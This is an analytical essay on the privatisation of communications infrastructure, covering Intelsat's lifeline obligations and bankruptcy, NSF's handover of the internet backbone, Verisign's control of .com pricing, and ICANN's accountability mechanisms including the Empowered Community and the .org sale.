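Lifeline countries could not use this power, because many had no other supplier. Katkin, who also advised GAO on its report, examined whether the new contracts left them worse off. The cost of satellite capacity had been falling for decades, and under the old rule of uniform rates, a poor country received any price cut that a rich one did. A cap protects only against increases, so if costs kept falling, a lifeline country could end up paying more than a large customer for the same service.

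Katkin answers that the FCC still regulated Intelsat's prices on routes between the United States and countries that no other carrier served. On these "thin routes" the company had to cut its price for ordinary telephone capacity by at least 4 per cent a year. He concludes that lifeline customers would never pay much more than the average. This seems too confident, because the FCC's rule did not cover calls between two African countries, for example. An index that ITSO negotiated with the company probably offered better protection, since it was meant to give lifeline customers market prices under certain conditions. ITSO's director general said that agreeing on how to calculate the index took several months, and admitted that the first phase of supervision had had some problems.

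Some poor countries were still too rich to qualify for lifeline status by income. In 2001, annual income per person was $830 in Kiribati and $950 in Bolivia, while the world average was above $5,000. Such a country could still qualify if it had very few telephones or no alternative supplier, but otherwise it had to pay the market price. Katkin accepts that competition might not help a small buyer if only a handful of operators are willing to serve it, and that it could pay more than it would have under the uniform rate.

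Critics also feared that Intelsat could not afford its duties. Its rivals had none, so they could take its profitable customers by charging slightly less and leave it with the unprofitable ones. When Congress opened American local telephone service to competition in 1996, it dealt with the same problem by making all carriers pay into a fund for rural customers who were expensive to serve, but nobody set up such a fund for satellites.

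But the duties were cheap to keep. A single satellite can cover as much as a third of the earth's surface, so adding one more remote customer costs almost nothing. Shortly before the transfer, thin routes accounted for only 13 per cent of INTELSAT's American circuits and 8 per cent of its American revenue. Some rivals claimed to envy Intelsat's monopoly on these routes. Katkin reports that the company was still serving every country and territory in 2005. This is weak evidence that the duties were binding, because the company had little to gain by breaking them. Its expensive obligation was to replace the satellites as they wore out, and it had to stay solvent to do that.

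### Could the duties survive a bankruptcy?

Before 2001 INTELSAT could ask its signatories for more capital if its revenue fell short. The new company could turn only to its shareholders and lenders, and both soon changed. Congress and the FCC repeatedly postponed the public share offering that the ORBIT Act required, and in October 2004 Congress allowed a private sale instead. In January 2005 four private-equity funds bought Intelsat for $5 billion, paying $3 billion in cash and taking on $2 billion of its debt. The handover thus concentrated ownership, which 143 signatories had shared in 2000, although it was supposed to spread ownership among public shareholders.

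According to ITSO, the new owners took $504.7 million in dividends in 2005, plus $71.5 million in fees. The next year Intelsat bought PanAmSat, which removed an important rival and left Intelsat with $11.4 billion of debt. ITSO put the cost of servicing that debt at about $1 billion a year, more than half of the two companies' combined revenue in 2005. ITSO was arguing a case and chose gloomy comments from credit analysts to support it, but the dividend and fee figures came from Intelsat's own filings with the US securities regulator.

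The FCC approved the PanAmSat purchase in June 2006. It called ITSO's fears of bankruptcy largely speculative but invited a separate petition about the licences. ITSO filed one in July. It pointed out that Hurricane Katrina's arrival in New Orleans had also been speculative a few days before it happened, and it asked for three changes:

- The FCC should link Intelsat's licences to the core principles.
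- Any successor to Intelsat, and any other operator using the orbital positions it had inherited, should have to sign a public services agreement with ITSO.
- Intelsat should give ITSO a lien or similar security over enough satellites to maintain basic global coverage, so that ITSO could take control of them and finance replacements if the company failed. ITSO estimated that five of the combined fleet of fifty-three would be enough.

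Katkin had argued a year earlier that the duties would survive a bankruptcy without such changes. A court might treat a lifeline contract like a lease, which normally binds whoever buys the property. Even if the court treated it as an ordinary contract, the company's insolvency would not end it automatically. A buyer would also need the FCC's approval to take over the licences, and Katkin thought the FCC should refuse anyone who would not honour the lifeline commitments.

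The argument about ordinary contracts is the weakest of these. American bankruptcy law also allows a bankrupt company, with the court's permission, to reject contracts it no longer wants. The other party can then claim damages, but a share of an insolvent company's money is a poor substitute for a telephone link. The argument about licences is stronger, although it relied on the FCC to insist on duties that the agency had not written into the licences.

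In 2008 the FCC granted part of what ITSO had asked for. It added a condition that Intelsat remain a party to the public services agreement and that nobody count as its successor for licensing purposes without taking on the agreement's obligations. Breaking the agreement could now put the company's licences at risk. But the FCC did not require the lien, so ITSO still had no way to take over a satellite or pay for a new one.

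In May 2020, Intelsat owed almost $15 billion and filed for protection under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. It emerged in early 2022 with about half as much debt and its satellite business still running. ITSO had been right that the debt was dangerous, but insolvency did not switch the satellites off, as Katkin had correctly predicted. Because the creditors kept the business together, the bankruptcy did not test whether someone who bought a few satellites at auction would have had to honour the lifeline contracts.

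In July 2025 SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, bought Intelsat. ITSO's 2006 petition had quoted SES's finance chief expressing interest in any orbital assets that Intelsat or PanAmSat might sell. If SES had bought only such assets, there could have been a dispute over whether it was a successor. But it bought the whole company, and a company normally keeps its contracts and licences when its shareholders change. If SES later moves the inherited positions to another subsidiary, the 2008 condition should oblige that subsidiary to take on the agreement too. The takeover also combined two of the world's largest satellite operators, so some customers lost an alternative supplier, although many of them could by then use newer networks such as Starlink.

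### One government's power over the network

While INTELSAT was a treaty organization, its members' national laws could not dictate whom it served. The new company had to obey American law, and critics worried that the United States would use that law to cut off its enemies. North Korea, Sudan and Zimbabwe, all eligible for lifeline service, were under American sanctions. Francis Lyall, a legal scholar whom Katkin quotes, doubted that ITSO could do much to stop such cutoffs.

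Katkin found that the sanctions in force exempted basic telephone service to all three. He thought a president acting alone probably could not withdraw the exemptions, because the main sanctions statute protects personal communication. Congress could, since American courts follow a later statute over an earlier treaty. Using satellites with foreign licences would not help, because the FCC could threaten the company's American licences.

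He nevertheless considered a loss of connectivity unlikely. The United States had never tried to have a country expelled from INTELSAT, and its WTO membership would make it harder to use telecommunications as a sanction. He also expected fewer countries to depend on Intelsat alone as commercial satellites multiplied, so cutting off its service would isolate fewer of them. The competition argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on American restraint, but it applies least to the countries that had no other carrier, which were most at risk.

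New services were easier to block than existing ones. In 2001 Intelsat planned to launch a satellite covering China, Russia, India and the Middle East on a Chinese rocket, and a Chinese state company had bought part of the satellite's capacity in advance. The State Department refused the export licence the launch needed, and Intelsat cancelled the satellite.

As INTELSAT's largest user, the United States already had great influence over it before 2001 and sometimes threatened to leave if it did not get its way. But other governments could outvote it on general policy in the old Assembly. After 2001, ITSO's Assembly could only ask the company or the American authorities to act. In early 2006, for example, it asked that approval of the PanAmSat purchase include protection against bankruptcy, but the FCC approved the purchase without it.

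### Who could enforce the duties

The sale did give lifeline customers one right they had lacked. Because the company had no immunity, a customer could sue it in an American court for breaking a lifeline contract, even if ITSO no longer existed. A small telephone administration might struggle to pay for such a case and would more likely ask ITSO for help, since the treaty requires the director general to assist lifeline customers in disputes with the company.

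ITSO started with enough money for twelve years, after which its members could close it by a two-thirds vote. Katkin calculated that fifty-one countries could block closure. About 110 countries and locations qualified for some lifeline protection, so he expected ITSO to continue if they still found it useful. It did continue, but under the treaty its money would then come from the company, through the public services agreement. A supervisor funded by the company it supervises may hesitate to start an expensive dispute, and ITSO's four professional staff would find one hard to manage in any case.

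The FCC could impose the strongest penalty, because the company needed American licences to operate most of its satellites. But the FCC answers to the American government. Lifeline countries could not instruct it or replace its members, so they had to persuade it, usually through ITSO.

Inmarsat, which provided satellite communications to ships, shows another way to enforce a residual duty. It too began as an intergovernmental organization, and when it became a company in 1999, it had to keep carrying distress and safety messages at sea. Its residual supervisor is the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO). The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, also helps enforce the duty by deciding which satellite services ships may rely on for distress calls. It has also recognized Iridium, a competitor, and IMSO oversees both companies. An operator that failed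 to meet the standard could lose its recognition, and ships could use the other service instead.

ITSO had no comparable alternative to offer. Its duties applied to one company and its successors, and no competitor had to take over service to a lifeline country if that company failed. The duties also covered only connection, price and equal access. Lifeline countries could object if Intelsat cut them off or overcharged them, but they had no say when its owners paid themselves dividends or took on the debt that later bankrupted it.

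## The internet backbone and .com: can competition replace public control?

INTELSAT's members wrote duties into the sale of their satellites and left a small treaty body to oversee them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did neither when it shut down its internet backbone in 1995. It relied on competition, expecting customers to leave any commercial network that treated them badly. NSF had also been paying a contractor to register internet names, and it let that contractor keep its monopoly and start charging the public.

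### A public network with a private operator

NSF set up its network, NSFNET, in the mid-1980s to give university researchers access to supercomputers. *Pricing the Internet* (Perlman, 1995) describes the network's three tiers. Each campus had its own network, a regional network linked the campuses in one area, and the backbone linked the regions over fast long-distance lines. Traffic between regions normally crossed the backbone, so nearly everyone depended on whoever ran it.

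In November 1987 NSF gave that job to Merit, a networking body set up by Michigan universities, together with IBM and the telephone company MCI. According to the history blog post *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, they bid $14 million for five years, while their competitors asked for $25 million and $40 million. MCI and IBM probably expected to lose money at first while learning a business that would become profitable later.

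NSF's acceptable use policy allowed only traffic that supported research and education, so a company could use the backbone for a joint project with a university but not to sell its products. NSF had no practical way to check a message's purpose and mostly trusted users to comply. Stephen Wolff, who managed the programme, read the policy generously. For example, he let MCI's commercial email service connect, reasoning that researchers might need to write to its customers. Wolff wanted private investment in the network and thought the government should withdraw once companies could provide the service themselves.

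The policy created a market next to the public network, because businesses needed another way to send the traffic that NSF would not carry. In 1991, three companies that served them, PSI, UUNET and CERFnet, agreed to set up the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX), where members exchanged traffic without charging one another by volume.

### The contractor goes into business

In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a nonprofit company, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to run the backbone for them. That September, NSF agreed to let ANS take on commercial users. The partners announced the new company a week later, but neither they nor NSF announced the permission. In 1991 ANS formed a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, which sold commercial access over the same lines that carried the government's traffic. Other companies didn't learn what NSF had agreed to until one of them asked the agency for the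 documents.

ANS now controlled the main route between regional networks while competing for their customers. It would not carry commercial traffic to a regional network that had not signed its agreement. ANS argued that its charges served the public because it planned to put part of the money into a fund for research and education networks. Its rivals saw a competitor using a public contract to set their prices. Perlman reports that Dialog, an information service, bought a connection from ANS CO+RE to reach the whole internet. Three-quarters of the regional networks at first refused to sign with ANS, so Dialog could reach only a quarter of the network.

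In late 1991 CIX asked ANS to connect on its standard terms, and ANS refused. Kesan and Shah consider the refusal rational because connecting would have ended ANS's monopoly on commercial access to NSFNET. PSI's chief executive, William Schrader, compared NSF's decision in early 1992 to "giving a federal park to K-mart". That March he and other critics complained to a House subcommittee. Three months later ANS connected to CIX for a trial period, and in 1994 it formally joined.

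NSF's inspector general investigated at Congress's request and found no record of why NSF had let ANS sell access, so investigators reconstructed the reasoning from interviews two years after the event. They also found no sign that anyone had reviewed the decision, but they considered commercial use consistent with NSF's mission. Kesan and Shah accept that the network should have gone private, but they argue that NSF should have asked for public comment and invited bids for the commercial rights. Sprint, PSI and UUNET were all selling similar services by 1992. Kesan and Shah attribute much of the trouble to the original agreement with Merit, which had not provided for commercial use.

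The episode reflects badly on NSF, but public control opened the agency to scrutiny. A competitor obtained the agreement by asking for it, a congressional committee heard complaints, and an inspector general with access to the files published NSF's failings, after which NSF changed how it worked.

### From one backbone to several

NSF published a draft plan for the handover in June 1992, received more than 240 pages of comments and issued a revised version in May 1993. Under the plan, several commercial backbones would replace the single public one. They would exchange traffic at four network access points, which NSF paid Sprint, Ameritech, Pacific Bell and MFS to run. Each regional network had to buy its long-distance service from a commercial backbone. None switched by the October 1994 deadline, but they did so over the next six months, and NSF shut its backbone down on 30 April 1995. In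 August 1996, NSF announced that it would stop sponsoring the access points too.

Kesan and Shah call this stage procedurally sound but object to what the plan left out. NSF set no minimum performance standards for the access points, although commenters had asked for them, and no rules about which networks had to exchange traffic with each other. Mitchell Kapor, who chaired CIX and led the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had called for such rules before the handover.

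The omission mattered because a network that can't get free "peering" has to pay a larger one to carry its traffic. Peering is the exchange of traffic between two networks' own customers, which networks traditionally did for free. Kesan and Shah explain the imbalance with two imaginary telephone companies in one city, one with 90 per cent of the customers and one with 10 per cent. If the companies aren't connected, the larger one's customers can call 90 per cent of the city and the smaller one's only 10 per cent. New customers will therefore pick the larger company, which makes it larger still. Economists call this a network effect. A rule that forces the companies to connect removes most of it, because customers of both can then call everyone.

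Without such a rule, the large backbones soon used their advantage. UUNET announced in 1997 that it would no longer peer with networks much smaller than itself. The public access points became congested, and the large backbones moved their traffic to private connections with one another, which small networks had no right to join. By 2000 five companies controlled 80 per cent of the backbone, and Level 3, a well-funded newcomer, struggled to get peering agreements from them. UUNET charged $875 per megabit, about twice what smaller backbones charged.

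Some of this evidence is weaker than Kesan and Shah suggest. Customers who paid double for a faster connection may simply have valued the speed, and they had five large suppliers to choose from. UUNET also complained, reasonably, that small networks and companies hosting websites were using its long-distance lines to carry their data without contributing to the cost. A rule that made all peering free would have encouraged this.

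The loss of information is harder to defend. Large backbones kept their peering terms secret and often made small networks sign nondisclosure agreements, so a small network could not find out whether a competitor had received a better offer. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, tried to bring the large companies together to discuss peering, but none came. Six years earlier, a company with a similar complaint could have asked NSF for the contract and taken the matter to Congress.

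Kesan and Shah mainly propose an interconnection policy that guarantees every network access on non-discriminatory terms. They also want the government to promote technical standards that make connecting easier. They worry about technologies that work well only within a single network, such as priority lanes for video, because these give customers another reason to choose the largest network. For future handovers, they recommend open procedures, competitive bidding, and contracts that settle in advance who may use a publicly funded system commercially. The advice about contracts seems the most useful, since it costs little and would have prevented much of the dispute over ANS. An interconnection policy would need a regulator to decide, case by case, whether two networks were similar enough to deserve the same terms.

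### Could NSF have done better?

The network's growth is the obvious reply to these criticisms. *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (Kende, 2015) reports that the number of internet users rose from 16 million in 1995 to probably more than 3 billion twenty years later. Michael Kende, who worked on backbone mergers at the FCC in the late 1990s, argues that the way NSF replaced its network contributed greatly to this growth. But he admits that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Netscape had just released its first web browser, which would probably have produced a surge of traffic under any arrangement. Growth is also weak evidence that small networks got fair terms.

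Shane Greenstein, an economist at Northwestern University, offered a different defence in a mailing-list message. He pointed out that NSF had managed only the backbone. Regional cooperatives, universities and laboratories ran everything else because NSF could not afford to. Its charter covered basic research and did not let it start new industries. Wolff also expected commercial users to bring costs down for researchers, and only private companies could serve both groups. Replying in *A Ridiculous Failure of Critical Infrastructure* (2009), Lee McKnight of Syracuse University added that NSF had no choice, since Congress had ordered it to end the subsidy.

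These arguments are convincing that NSF should not have kept the backbone, but they don't explain why it set no rules for exchanging traffic. NSF chose and paid the operators of the access points, so it could have written performance and access conditions into their contracts without running an industry. Such conditions might have lapsed when the payments ended, and anything more permanent would have needed the FCC or Congress. Congress did not dictate the details either. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, Wolff and his colleagues made most of the important decisions themselves, faster than Congress could develop a policy.

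*Privatization and Commercialization of the Internet Infrastructure* (Frischmann, 2001) argues that even a perfectly competitive market would build too little of the network. Someone who publishes free information online benefits strangers who pay nothing for it, but she buys only as much internet service as is worthwhile to her. Market demand is therefore smaller than the network's value to society. Frischmann grants that private firms contributed immensely to the internet, and he doesn't directly advocate more regulation. His point limits what we should expect of competition, which can make providers accountable to paying customers but not to the other people who benefit, since they have no payments to withhold.

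### Who runs the backbone now

The five companies that dominated in 2000 did not keep newcomers out permanently. Kende found in 2015 that only Sprint, among the largest backbones of 1995, remained in its original form. The others had merged or dropped away, and newcomers had replaced them. Level 3 became one of the largest backbones and in 2003 bought Genuity, one of the five that had dominated in 2000. Networks also had many more places to connect, because hundreds of exchange points had opened around the world, some of them owned by the networks that used them.

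Kende argued in a 2000 FCC paper that the industry was competitive enough to need no interconnection rules, and Kesan and Shah complained that he gave no evidence. The later turnover among backbone companies partly supports him, but his 2015 account includes no market shares, and a new group of companies could be as dominant as the old one. Shares are also harder to interpret now because most internet traffic is video, and specialized delivery networks carry much of it from computers close to the viewer, so it may never cross a traditional backbone. So it is unclear whether the backbone is more or less concentrated in 2026 than in 2000.

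Governments helped keep the market open. American and European authorities made MCI sell its internet business before merging with WorldCom, which owned UUNET, and European regulators later opposed WorldCom's attempt to buy Sprint. Either merger could have given one company the power to set terms for everyone else. Competition replaced public management of the backbone, but public agencies still had to stop competitors from combining.

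Competition gave most power to customers who could use several suppliers. A large company or internet provider can buy from two backbones and shift its traffic to the cheaper one. A small network can also change suppliers, but it can't avoid a backbone whose customers it needs to reach, because every route to them ends on that backbone. Households don't choose a backbone and depend on their internet provider to choose well.

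The online service AOL bought ANS, the contractor NSF had favoured, in 1995, and WorldCom later took ANS over. The handover of the backbone thus gave some incumbents a head start but no permanent protection. The favoured contractor for internet names, however, has kept its position for more than thirty years.

### One registry for .com

An internet address has to lead to the same place for everyone, so a single registry keeps the master list of names ending in .com. NSF gave this work to Network Solutions in 1993, under a five-year agreement worth about $4 million. Two years later Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor, bought the company. Network Solutions then asked NSF to let it charge people to register names. NSF agreed to a fee of $100 for the first two years and $50 a year after that.

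Ellen and Peter Rony, who wrote a book on domain names, call this the "jackpot amendment". In 1996 Network Solutions was registering more than 70,000 names a month, which would bring in $7 million a month if every customer paid. NSF required the company to put 30 per cent into a fund for improving the internet. The remaining $4.9 million a month was more than the original agreement had promised for five years. More than 90 per cent of the company's transactions with new customers needed no human attention, so its costs were low. Kesan and Shah argue that NSF should have invited bids, as it should have done with ANS. Several small companies were running experimental registries by early 1996, though none had shown that it could handle the volume of .com.

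The US Department of Commerce, which took over the agreement from NSF, introduced competition in 1999 by splitting the business. Network Solutions remained the registry, but competing registrars could sell .com names to the public. Each paid Network Solutions a wholesale fee per name, which fell to $6 a year in January 2000. Customers who disliked one registrar could move their names to another. They were better off than under the earlier $50 fee because registrars competed and the wholesale fee was limited.

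The company negotiated from a strong position. Its agreement did not make clear what would happen to the registry after the agreement expired, and Network Solutions said it would continue without government supervision. In March 1999, shortly before ICANN was to choose the first competing registrars, the company also redirected users of the public directory of domain owners to its own website and claimed to own the directory. In the settlement that September, it gave up some of these claims but kept its exclusive position for four more years. In March 2000, Verisign agreed to buy Network Solutions for $21 billion, compared with a 1995 price of $3.9 million, according to Kesan and Shah.

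Verisign has run .com ever since. When ICANN approved a new agreement in 2001, one of its directors, Karl Auerbach, said that "the public lost" because he wanted other companies to have a chance to bid. Kesan and Shah warned that the franchise could last forever. The contract now gives Verisign a presumptive right to renewal, so it will normally keep .com unless it seriously breaches the terms. The latest renewal came in November 2024 (Piti, 2026, *TLD and .com domain price increase in 2026*).

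### What it costs to leave

The wholesale price of a .com name has been $10.26 a year since September 2024. In April 2026 Verisign announced an increase to $10.97 from 1 November, the maximum its contracts allow (Murphy, *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*, 2026). Verisign is allowed to raise the price by up to 7 per cent in each of the last four years of a six-year period. *VeriSign announces price increase* (Domain Name Wire, 2026) calculates that the price will reach $13.42 by the end of the current period if Verisign makes the maximum increase each time.

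Owners have little reason to leave .com over a small price increase, because switching would cost them more. Suppose a small business would lose $2,000 by changing its internet address, counting new signs, missed emails and customers who can't find it. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $2,000 is worth $100 a year, so the business is better off staying unless .com costs at least $100 a year more than the alternative. More generally, a monopolist can charge existing customers a yearly premium of up to the switching cost multiplied by the interest rate before they have a reason to leave. An extra 71 cents is far below that limit. Changing registrars doesn't help, because every registrar pays Verisign the same wholesale price.

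Someone choosing a first address has no such costs and plenty of alternatives. Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026) puts .com and .net together at 179.1 million names, about 45 per cent of the total. Verisign's need to attract new customers doesn't seem to have held the price down for existing ones, though in theory it could. Domain Incite's *com is shrinking but Verisign raises prices again anyway* reported that the company went ahead with its 2024 increase while the number of names it managed was falling. Some people who avoid .com still end up with Verisign, because it also runs .net. Murphy's *net prices going up* (2026) reported that Verisign will raise the wholesale price of a .net name from $10.91 to $12.00 in March 2027.

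The contractual limit, not competition, therefore determines what existing owners pay. Whether it is strict enough depends on whether one compares the price with inflation or looks at Verisign's profits. The new price is 83 per cent above the $6 charged in 2000, but American consumer prices have nearly doubled since then, so a .com name has become slightly cheaper in real terms. But Verisign's operating margin in 2025 was 68 per cent, according to Domain Name Wire, and a company facing real competition could rarely keep so much of its revenue. Owners who can pay in advance can protect themselves a little by renewing for up to ten years before an increase takes effect.

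### The public control that remains

The US government still helps set this price. Verisign's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which includes its annual report, lists two agreements for .com: one with ICANN, which coordinates the naming system, and one with the Department of Commerce. Verisign needs only an agreement with ICANN for .net. The Department stopped supervising ICANN in 2016 but kept its agreement on .com.

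According to Murphy, the Biden administration's Commerce Department wanted lower prices when the parties negotiated the current terms, and Verisign responded by calling for regulation of the registrars' retail prices. Verisign complains that registrars can charge whatever they like while its own price is limited. The difference is justified, because an owner can move a name from an expensive registrar to a cheaper one but can't move it to another registry. The Department failed to get a limit below 7 per cent, so public control does restrict Verisign's price, but not very strictly.

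ICANN has less reason to press for a lower price. Verisign pays it about 26 cents a year for each .com name, whatever the wholesale price is, so ICANN doesn't gain or lose money when the price rises. The Commerce Department answers to American voters, but people and businesses all over the world own .com names. An owner in Brazil or India who thinks the price is too high can give up an established address, or wait for the next negotiation and hope that US officials secure a lower price.

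## Internet names and numbers: can a community hold a private steward to account?

ICANN agrees the .com contract with Verisign and also coordinates the top level of the internet's names and numbers, including the root zone, which is the master list of top-level domains. This coordination work is known as the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. On 1 October 2016, the US Commerce Department gave up its contract with ICANN for this work and its power to approve every change to the root zone.

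While the contract lasted, the Department could refuse to renew it, so someone outside ICANN could impose a serious penalty. To replace that check, the planners of the handover wrote bylaws that let five groups already involved in ICANN's work overrule the board on some matters and dismiss its members.

### Five bodies with one vote each

The five groups together form the Empowered Community:

- The Address Supporting Organization (ASO) consists of the five regional registries that distribute internet addresses to network operators.
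- The Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) brings together managers of national domains such as Brazil's .br.
- The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) includes the registries and registrars of domains such as .com, as well as business and non-commercial users.
- The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) speaks for individual internet users.
- The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) represents governments.

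Each body has one vote, however many people it represents. ICANN's deputy general counsel explained in Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* that the Empowered Community is an association under California law, without staff, directors or offices. It can still sue ICANN, which has agreed not to dispute its legal standing.

The planners could have made internet users members of ICANN, but nobody could have drawn up a list of them all. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* adds that membership might have brought uncertain legal duties. California law also provides for a narrower role, the "designator", which can appoint and remove directors but lacks a member's other rights. The planners made the Empowered Community ICANN's only designator and gave it further powers through the bylaws.

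NTIA (2016) counted seven community powers when it assessed the plan for the Commerce Department. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) list nine, mainly because they state some powers separately and add a right to enforce the others in court. ICANN's public web page *Empowered Community* also lists nine, but it includes a right to inspect records and start investigations instead of the enforcement right. The table groups the main powers under seven headings.

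| Power | Votes required from the five bodies | Known use to October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject a budget or a strategic or operating plan | Four in favour, at most one against | None |
| Reject a change to the standard bylaws | Three in favour, at most one against | One attempt, in 2026, which failed |
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws | Three in favour, at most one against | 2017, 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
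| Remove one director | Depends on who nominated the director | None |
| Recall the whole board except the president | Four in favour, at most one against | None |
| Request reconsideration or start an independent review | Usually three in favour, at most one against | One attempt, in 2025, which failed |
| Make the board look again at its refusal to act on a review of the IANA functions | Four in favour, at most one against | None |

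The fundamental bylaws protect the arrangement itself, including the right to independent review, so the board can't change them without the community's consent. Other bylaw changes take effect unless the community rejects them.

Rejecting a board decision takes several steps. Suppose a user objects to ICANN's next budget. She must persuade one of the Empowered Community's five member bodies, under that body's own rules, to accept her petition within 21 days of the board's notice. That body then has seven more days to find a second one to support it. If it succeeds, ICANN holds a public forum, after which each of the five bodies has 21 days to support the petition, object or abstain, with silence counted as abstention.

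The bylaws require four of the five bodies to support rejecting a budget, so any two can save it by doing nothing. A standard bylaw change survives if two bodies object to rejecting it or three abstain. The GAC loses its vote when the board's decision implements GAC advice, so governments can't use that vote to protect a decision they shaped.

The board has sixteen voting directors. A Nominating Committee chooses eight, the ASO, ccNSO and GNSO choose two each, and the At-Large community chooses one. The president, whom the Empowered Community can't remove, holds the last seat. Removing one of the Nominating Committee's eight requires three bodies in favour and at most one against. A body that nominated a director on its own can remove that director by a three-quarters vote. Before taking office, directors sign a resignation letter that takes effect if the community removes them.

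Directors don't have to follow their nominators' instructions, because the bylaws require them to act in what they reasonably believe are ICANN's best interests. If an attempt to remove a director reaches a public forum and then fails, that director can't face another attempt for the rest of the term. This protects directors from harassment, but it means that critics who act too early can lose their only chance.

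### Appeals, and the option of moving the IANA functions

A person or organization that wants to challenge ICANN without the help of the five bodies has two main options. They can ask for reconsideration, in which case a board committee makes a recommendation and the full board decides. Or they can request an independent review if ICANN has directly harmed them by breaking its bylaws or articles of incorporation.

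Three panellists hear an independent review. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third. The bylaws say they should be chosen from a standing panel of at least seven experts, but ICANN still listed setting up that panel as unfinished work in October 2021. The three panellists examine the facts afresh, and the bylaws describe their decisions as binding and enforceable in court. However, they can't replace the board's reasonable business judgement with their own, and they can't rule on disputes over internet addresses or over who runs a national domain.

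The bylaws also bar anyone from challenging the terms of a registry agreement that was in force on 1 October 2016, or of its renewals, on the ground that they exceed ICANN's mission. The .com contract was in force on that date, so Verisign, like other incumbents, entered the new arrangement with its existing terms protected from this kind of challenge. The parties to these contracts can still contest them on other grounds.

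The planners also gave the community a way to seek a new operator for the naming part of the IANA work, which ICANN does through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers. Community teams review the affiliate's performance, and a serious failure can lead to a working group that considers giving the work to someone else. If ICANN's board refuses to create the group or to follow its recommendations, the Empowered Community can make the board reconsider but cannot order the move.

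Some other users of the IANA functions can leave more easily. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards, has an agreement with ICANN from 2000 that either side can cancel with six months' notice. But moving the IANA functions would change only who maintains the official lists. ICANN would still decide which new domains to create and which companies may run them, and these decisions cause most of the disputes.

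### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private-equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry, Public Interest Registry, was also a nonprofit. Earlier that year ICANN had removed the limit on the registry's price increases, although most people who commented on the plan had objected. Charities and other nonprofits that had used .org addresses for years feared that a commercial owner would raise prices, knowing that leaving would be expensive for them.

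The sale needed ICANN's consent under the registry contract. The Empowered Community had no power to approve or reject it, so opponents would have had to challenge the board's handling of it or threaten to remove directors. On 31 December 2019 the ASO asked to inspect ICANN's records on how ICANN would decide, saying it wanted to find out whether it might need to use its community powers.

The ASO deals with addresses, not names, and rarely comments on domains like .org. That may have helped its request, because ICANN can refuse requests it considers commercially or politically motivated, and the ASO would have been harder to accuse of such motives than the other bodies. ICANN still refused, and its general counsel, John Jeffrey, replied that the inspection right covered only financial records and board minutes, and that neither dealt with the sale. He invited the ASO to submit a narrower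 request. Domain Incite concluded that this special right was in many ways weaker than the disclosure policy open to any member of the public.

In April 2020 Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, wrote to ICANN urging it to reject the sale. ICANN is a Californian public-benefit corporation, so the attorney general supervises it and can take it to court. About two weeks later, on 30 April, the board refused its consent, objecting that the deal would replace a nonprofit with a company answerable to investors and leave the registry with $360 million of debt.

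A 2022 retrospective by Drazek, Carter and colleagues credits the new arrangements with part of this outcome. All seven contributors had helped prepare the handover. They write that the board "chose to concede" when the attorney general intervened, but also that the prospect of a community challenge "cast a long shadow" over the directors' deliberations.

The evidence for the attorney general's influence is stronger. By the contributors' own account, ICANN's legal staff had recommended the transfer, and none of the five bodies had filed a petition against it. A community challenge would have needed the support of three bodies and months of argument, while the attorney general could go to court on his own. The directors may already have had doubts before his letter arrived, but the timing suggests that the letter mattered more than a possible community challenge.

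The nonprofits still deserve some credit, because their public campaign gave the attorney general a reason to act. Their objections were only voice, in Mueller's sense, until an official who could impose consequences took them up. But Becerra answered to Californian voters, and a charity in Kenya with a .org address had no more claim on him than it once had on the Commerce Department. Drazek and colleagues acknowledge a related worry, that interested parties might lobby the attorney general's office for results they couldn't get within ICANN.

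The planners had considered that a future board might try to leave California to avoid legal pressure, so changing ICANN's articles of incorporation now requires the approval of three-quarters of the directors and the consent of the Empowered Community. The attorney general is therefore a residual supervisor in practice, although the new arrangements were supposed to work without a government in charge.

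### What a successful review achieves

Sophia Bekele says more than a dozen independent reviews, including one she brought, have followed since ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains in 2012. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she argues that claimants can win and still get nothing useful. She gives no overall count of wins and losses, but Domain Incite, which is independent of her dispute, reported in early 2020 that ICANN lost such cases fairly regularly.

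Bekele founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run .africa. In 2015 a review panel found that ICANN's board had broken ICANN's bylaws in handling the application. ICANN later gave .africa to a competitor. DotConnectAfrica sued and lost because the court held it to its earlier statement to the panel that it had no other forum for its complaint. Bekele alleges that, as a result, evidence of misconduct by ICANN's staff never came to trial.

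Her other examples follow a similar pattern. Dot Registry won in 2016, and the panel ordered ICANN to pay it $235,000, but it did not get the domains it wanted, including .inc and .llc. Namecheap, a registrar, won on its claim that ICANN had not been transparent about contracts for .org and other domains, but the contracts did not change. The dispute over .persiangulf ended in January 2026, after eleven years and more than $274,000 in panel fees. By then the claimant company had been dissolved for more than seven years, and apparently no one in the case had noticed.

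Bekele has a personal stake, and she chose cases that support her argument. The .africa and Dot Registry decisions also came before the 2016 bylaws, so they are weak evidence about the present system. ICANN also paid costs when the panels ordered it to, so it did not ignore them entirely. But a panel decides only whether the board broke the rules, so a board that has broken them can often make the same choice again by following proper procedure.

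Amazon fared better than DotConnectAfrica and Dot Registry. ICANN's board turned down Amazon's application to run .amazon after Brazil and Peru objected. A review panel ruled for Amazon in 2017, and the company, which could afford to keep going for years, received the domain in 2020. Bekele says it took political intervention to settle the matter, but the review still helped Amazon overcome the objections of two governments.

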